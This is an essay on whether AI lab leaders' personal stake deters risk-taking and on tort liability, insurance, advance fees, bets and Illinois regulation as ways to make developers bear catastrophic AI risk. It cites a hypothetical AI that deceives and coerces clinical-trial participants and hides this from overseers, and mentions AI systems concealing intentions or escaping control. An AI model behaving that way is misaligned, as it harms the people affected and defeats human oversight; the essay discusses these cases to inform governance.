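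Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some leaders accept the arguments in the abstract but don't feel that they and their friends might really die. They offer this as a guess, and it is hard to test. But leaders might believe their own estimates and continue anyway. For someone who counts only their own survival, the waiting rule gave thresholds of 9% to 20%, which overlap with Amodei's range. This doesn't show that Amodei reasons selfishly, but it means we can't infer from his decision to continue that he disbelieves his own numbers.

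A few people might not regard extinction as the worst outcome. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The prospect of dying with everyone else would do little to deter anyone who took that view.

The people who run AI companies also tend to be less worried about the risks than others who have thought about them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people in 2015 already worried that controlling superintelligence would be very hard, but that OpenAI's founders were not among them and had convinced themselves that things would be fine.

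*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem, in which the most optimistic of several groups decides for everyone because any of them can act alone. Suppose ten labs have a system that is too dangerous to launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One lab may therefore launch even if all ten leaders are afraid of dying and the other nine rightly hold back. Real labs read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes are not independent. This could lower the chance that any lab launches, but it also means a shared mistaken belief may lead them all to launch.

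### Bankers who lost their own money

The financial crisis of 2008 offers better evidence than stories about inventors, because researchers could compare many people with different amounts at stake. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) compared how much the chief executives of almost 100 large American banks had invested in their banks before the crisis with how the banks then performed. They found no evidence that banks did better when the chief executive had a larger stake, as they should have if a large stake made executives prudent. They found some evidence that banks did worse when the chief executive's incentives matched the shareholders' more closely. The executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crash, and lost about $30 million on average.

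Shares are an imperfect form of skin in the game, though. Shareholders keep the gains if a gamble works, but creditors and taxpayers may bear much of the loss if it fails. Executives may also have come out ahead overall. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that between 2000 and their banks' collapse in 2008, the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. So the poor results of banks whose leaders held many shares might reflect bad incentives as well as mistaken beliefs.

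*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at how finance workers handled their own homes to separate the effects of bad incentives from those of mistaken beliefs. It compared 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of turning loans such as mortgages into tradable securities, with 400 lawyers and 400 stock analysts who did not specialise in property. Managers who knew that house prices were about to crash could have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither between 2004 and 2006, and some groups bought especially aggressively. No bonus rewarded them for overpaying for a family home, so they most likely didn't see the crash coming.

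Evidence from finance only partly applies to extinction risk. People may fear death much more than losing money, which they can earn again. But AI leaders have less chance to correct a mistaken belief, because bankers could study earlier housing crashes and nobody has seen an AI cause extinction. The managers also seem to have missed the danger of a housing crash, whereas many AI leaders openly discuss the danger of extinction. The managers' home purchases are therefore good evidence that a personal stake doesn't correct a false belief, but weak evidence about people who see a danger and carry on.

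### Fear inside the AI companies

Shared danger does seem to make some people more careful. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

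The companies also say they are being careful. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

According to Mills, some lab employees fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Extinction would kill executives and employees alike, so it can't explain why they disagree. Executives may have more to gain from continuing, or they may read the evidence differently. The employees could also be wrong. In any case, the threat of death has not been enough to make them agree.

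It is also hard to tell how much of the caution comes from fear of extinction. A company might withhold a model because criminals could use it for hacking, or because it expects lawsuits and bad publicity, and it would survive to face any of these. Withholding a model from the public also does not remove the danger if the company keeps using it, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios ("Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe").

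Altman's public comments suggest that personal danger may not be enough to make a lab leader slow down while rivals keep going. When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. A leader who is afraid of dying but doubts that stopping alone would help has good reason to want limits that bind rivals too.

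## The gap between what a company can lose and what society can lose

Lab leaders risk their lives along with everyone else, but a company can lose only its assets. The threat of damages therefore deters a company less when its mistakes could cost more than it can pay.

Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines the term as lacking enough assets to compensate the victims fully, and notes that even a large firm can be judgment-proof if the catastrophe is big enough. (Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.)

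### What a company expects to pay

Suppose a company with assets A takes a risk that has probability p of causing harm H. No court can collect more than A, so the company expects to pay

p × min(H, A)

while society expects to lose p × H. If p is 0.2%, H is $1 trillion and A is $50 billion, the company expects to pay $100 million and society expects to lose $2 billion.

This gap affects which safety measures a company will buy. Halving the probability of the catastrophe would save society $1 billion on average but the company only $50 million, so managers who looked only at the money would not spend $200 million to do it. They would also spend nothing to cut the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because either amount would bankrupt the company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this point in Noema, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

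There is evidence that companies behave this way. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, and one that found compulsory insurance can help.

Even a very valuable company can have this problem, because its market value depends on the profits investors expect. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than the $1 trillion in the example, but a catastrophe caused by one of Anthropic's own models could destroy most of that value in a day. If the shares fell by 98%, $35 billion would be left.

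Shareholders would still lose the other 98%, even though the victims could not collect it. The formula therefore understates how much the owners of a valuable company stand to lose. A 0.2% chance of losing $1.75 trillion is an expected loss of $3.5 billion, which is more than society's expected loss in the example.

For large enough harms, society can lose far more than a company can. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) noted that US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, and the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion. Weil described a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning $100 billion. The expected cost to the world in deaths would be $80 billion. The company would expect to gain $50 billion, and the risk of losing its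 entire $1.75 trillion value would add only $1.75 million to its expected costs.

No court would collect even that much after extinction, so several people have proposed ways to make companies pay beforehand.

### Damages for a near miss

In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil writes that he believes most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation. He would use tort law, under which people sue those who have injured them, to charge companies for these risks after a near miss. A near miss is a harm small enough to be compensated that shows a much larger one could have happened. The company would pay compensation for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

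In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 in compensation.

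The $2 billion award equals society's expected loss, but the company pays it only if a near miss happens. If the chance of a near miss was 10% when the company decided to deploy the system, its expected payment was $200 million. To raise that to $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates the award by multiplying the expected catastrophic harm by the plaintiff's share of the total compensable harm, but he describes that total in two ways. He first defines it as the harm the company's actions were expected to cause, which makes awards larger when near misses are rare. Later he treats it as the harm the system "has actually done", which leaves the award at $2 billion however unlikely the near miss was.

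Only the first reading gives the company the right incentive, and even then the company may be unable to pay.

| Chance of a near miss | Expected payment if the award is always $2 billion | Award needed to make the expected payment $2 billion | What a company with $50 billion would expect to pay of that award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
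| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $2 million | $2 trillion | $50 million |

The judgment-proof problem returns once the chance of a near miss falls below 4%, because 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. Below that chance, no award this company could pay is large enough.

Weil admits that his scheme depends on near misses, or "warning shots". In *The limits of liability* (2024), he writes that if they are unlikely, developers will have too little incentive to reduce uninsurable risks. Near misses don't have to happen, as long as companies expect that they might. He doesn't see strong reasons to think they will be rare. But an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its intentions until it could succeed, and Weil says that the clinical-trial system could have done more harm by waiting.

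Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures without preventing the large ones. To discourage this, Weil's formula has another term that raises the award if the precautions that would have prevented the near miss would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. For example, making a system more honest in general to stop it from lying to patients would probably reduce both risks, while a filter that blocked certain phrases in recruitment letters would reduce only the risk of the small failure. A jury would have to judge how closely the two risks were linked.

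American courts are unlikely to adopt the scheme on their own. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation. The clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where wrongdoers escape liability. Weil told Filan that courts had not followed their advice and probably would not follow his, although a legislature could change the rules.

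Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that near misses linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that courts would make erratic estimates of those risks. Companies might then find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil answers that a jury doesn't have to be accurate in each case, only unbiased on average. A jury would also know more than a regulator could beforehand, because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to the concern about erratic estimates, but averaging works best over many cases, and there may be only one or two near misses before a catastrophe.

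### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout would have developers pay the government a fee upfront for every large training run, and the government would cover the damage if a disaster followed. The fee would depend on the risk, so a run with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would require a fee of about $2 billion, whether or not there was ever a near miss.

Existing government schemes of this kind set prices crudely. Under the American scheme for nuclear power, operators paid a fee based on a plant's maximum output, so running the plant more safely did not lower the fee. Trout wants to base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would pay people more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, which is designed to make honest answers earn the most. Because developers would have a reason to understate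 the danger, the government could ignore a company's own estimates when setting its fee. The fees could help pay for safety research.

In a footnote, Trout admits that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. No government could pay out after extinction, so for these risks the scheme would be a tax rather than insurance. The tax could still deter companies, because they would pay it in advance.

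Weil generally likes taxes on harmful activities, but he doubts that a tax on AI risk would work. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks. He told Filan that if officials could measure the risk at launch, they could simply decide whether to allow the launch. Expert surveys don't solve this problem, because the experts may all be wrong. Weil's own scheme has the same difficulty, because a jury would have to estimate the risk as it stood when the company deployed the system. The jury would have more evidence than officials have at launch, but only after a near miss.

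### Compulsory insurance against catastrophe

A private insurer could also charge for risk in advance. With its own money at stake, it would have a reason to inspect the company and refuse cover if the company was careless. But companies have little reason to insure against losses they could never pay, so governments would have to require them to buy cover.

In the 2025 article, Trout asks which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout used figures from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. After its listing, Anthropic could probably survive such a claim easily.

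Trout concludes that judgment-proofness (a company's inability to pay the damages it owes) is not the main problem, and that competition and overconfidence matter at least as much. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Even if he is right, that does not show that a company could pay for a catastrophe. At $10 million a life, $20 billion covers only 2,000 deaths.

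Trout recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or critical infrastructure. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more, and could not buy it from its own insurance company. After talking to insurers, Trout expects few to offer much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If the companies failed to form one, the government would force insurers to pool the risk.

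Such policies would close little of the financial gap. Adding $20 billion of insurance to the $50 billion company raises the expected payout from $100 million to $140 million, while society's expected loss stays at $2 billion. Insurance would have to work mainly through inspections and conditions of cover, and insurers have a mixed record of preparing for new dangers. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but many property insurers had not recognised their exposure and lost heavily.

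Extinction is uninsurable. Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes will also prevent extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. This seems reasonable when both have the same cause, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, but less convincing when their causes differ. For example, better screening of customers who ask about viruses might prevent a terrorist attack, but it wouldn't help against a model that pursued its own aims.

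Weil wants a stricter version, in which the required insurance grows with the worst harm a system could do. A company that could not find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover the harm on its own, could not deploy the system. If the worst case was $1 trillion, this would probably amount to a ban, since no insurer would come close to covering it. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, much as it does under the precautionary principle.

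### Bets that the optimist pays in advance

*Betting on bad futures* describes a way to bet on extinction, even though nobody would be left to collect the winnings. In this arrangement, which the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012, the person who expects the world to end gets the money now, while they can still enjoy it. If the world survives, they pay back more than they received.

Caplan (2017), an economist who found Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a similar bet Caplan later made with Greg Colbourn.

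These bets record a disagreement, but they give the optimist very little skin in the game. Doubling $100 in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Extinction would also wipe out any money Caplan kept in a savings account until 2030, so the bet is better for him than an account that pays less than that, however likely he thinks extinction is.

The same would be true of an AI company that paid the public $1 billion now and got $2 billion back in 2040 if humanity survived. It would lose the money only if money had become useless, and it would get the same refund whether or not it had been careful. Trout's fee would be a better deterrent, because the company could lower the fee by reducing the risk and would never get the money back.

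### Liability or direct regulation

Governments could instead tell companies what they must do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, discuss what tort law can do before and after regulators act. According to Weil's reply, they want tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place, because they doubt tort law can deal with very large harms. They also worry that the law changes too slowly and that irrational developers will ignore the threat of being sued.

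Weil thinks regulators know too little to take the lead. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI systems safe, so officials cannot write rules that would ensure it. A company that expects to pay for the risks it creates has a reason to look for better safety methods than the rules require. Weil accepts that some direct regulation is needed, for example where developers release models openly or cannot protect them from foreign governments' hackers.

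Liability may also discourage companies from looking for danger. If a company could owe $2 billion for a risk that its own tests revealed, its managers might prefer not to run them. Weil's rule would count what the company should have known as well as what it knew, but outsiders would find it hard to prove what a missing test would have shown. Ramakrishnan called tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He noted that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, and argued that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to investigate them.

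Weil's argument about ignorance is strongest against detailed technical rules. It is weaker against inspections, or an order to stop until a company has better evidence of safety, because a regulator can demand evidence without knowing how to build a safe system. Regulation also doesn't require a near miss first, which is an advantage for risks that may give no warning. Weil himself says that if developers sincerely and reasonably believe a deadly system is safe, nothing short of a ban would help.

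### The Illinois bills of 2026

Illinois legislators considered both reducing liability and adding regulation. Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers of the most powerful models from liability for critical harms. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

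In the earlier example, this would have cut a non-reckless company's expected payment from $100 million to nothing. It would also have created an odd incentive, since a company could be liable for injuring 99 people but not for injuring 100. Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible".

OpenAI backed the bill, saying this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported Senate Bill 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents. Senate Bill 3261 would also make developers liable for certain harms to children.

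OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes its written testimony: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." The company said it had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards and had been silent about the liability shield. This explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main provision and Cutinello reported that the bill was OpenAI's initiative. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and did not pass.

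The bill that Anthropic had supported became Senate Bill 315, and OpenAI endorsed it too. It passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, The X Radio reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires.

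The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the larger fine is less than a six-hundredth of the $2 billion expected loss to society in the example. The fines are for violations such as failing to hire an auditor or report an incident, so a developer can obey every rule and still release a dangerous model if its own safety plan allows it. The audits may matter more than the fines because developers must publish redacted audit reports, which insurers and courts could use before a catastrophe.
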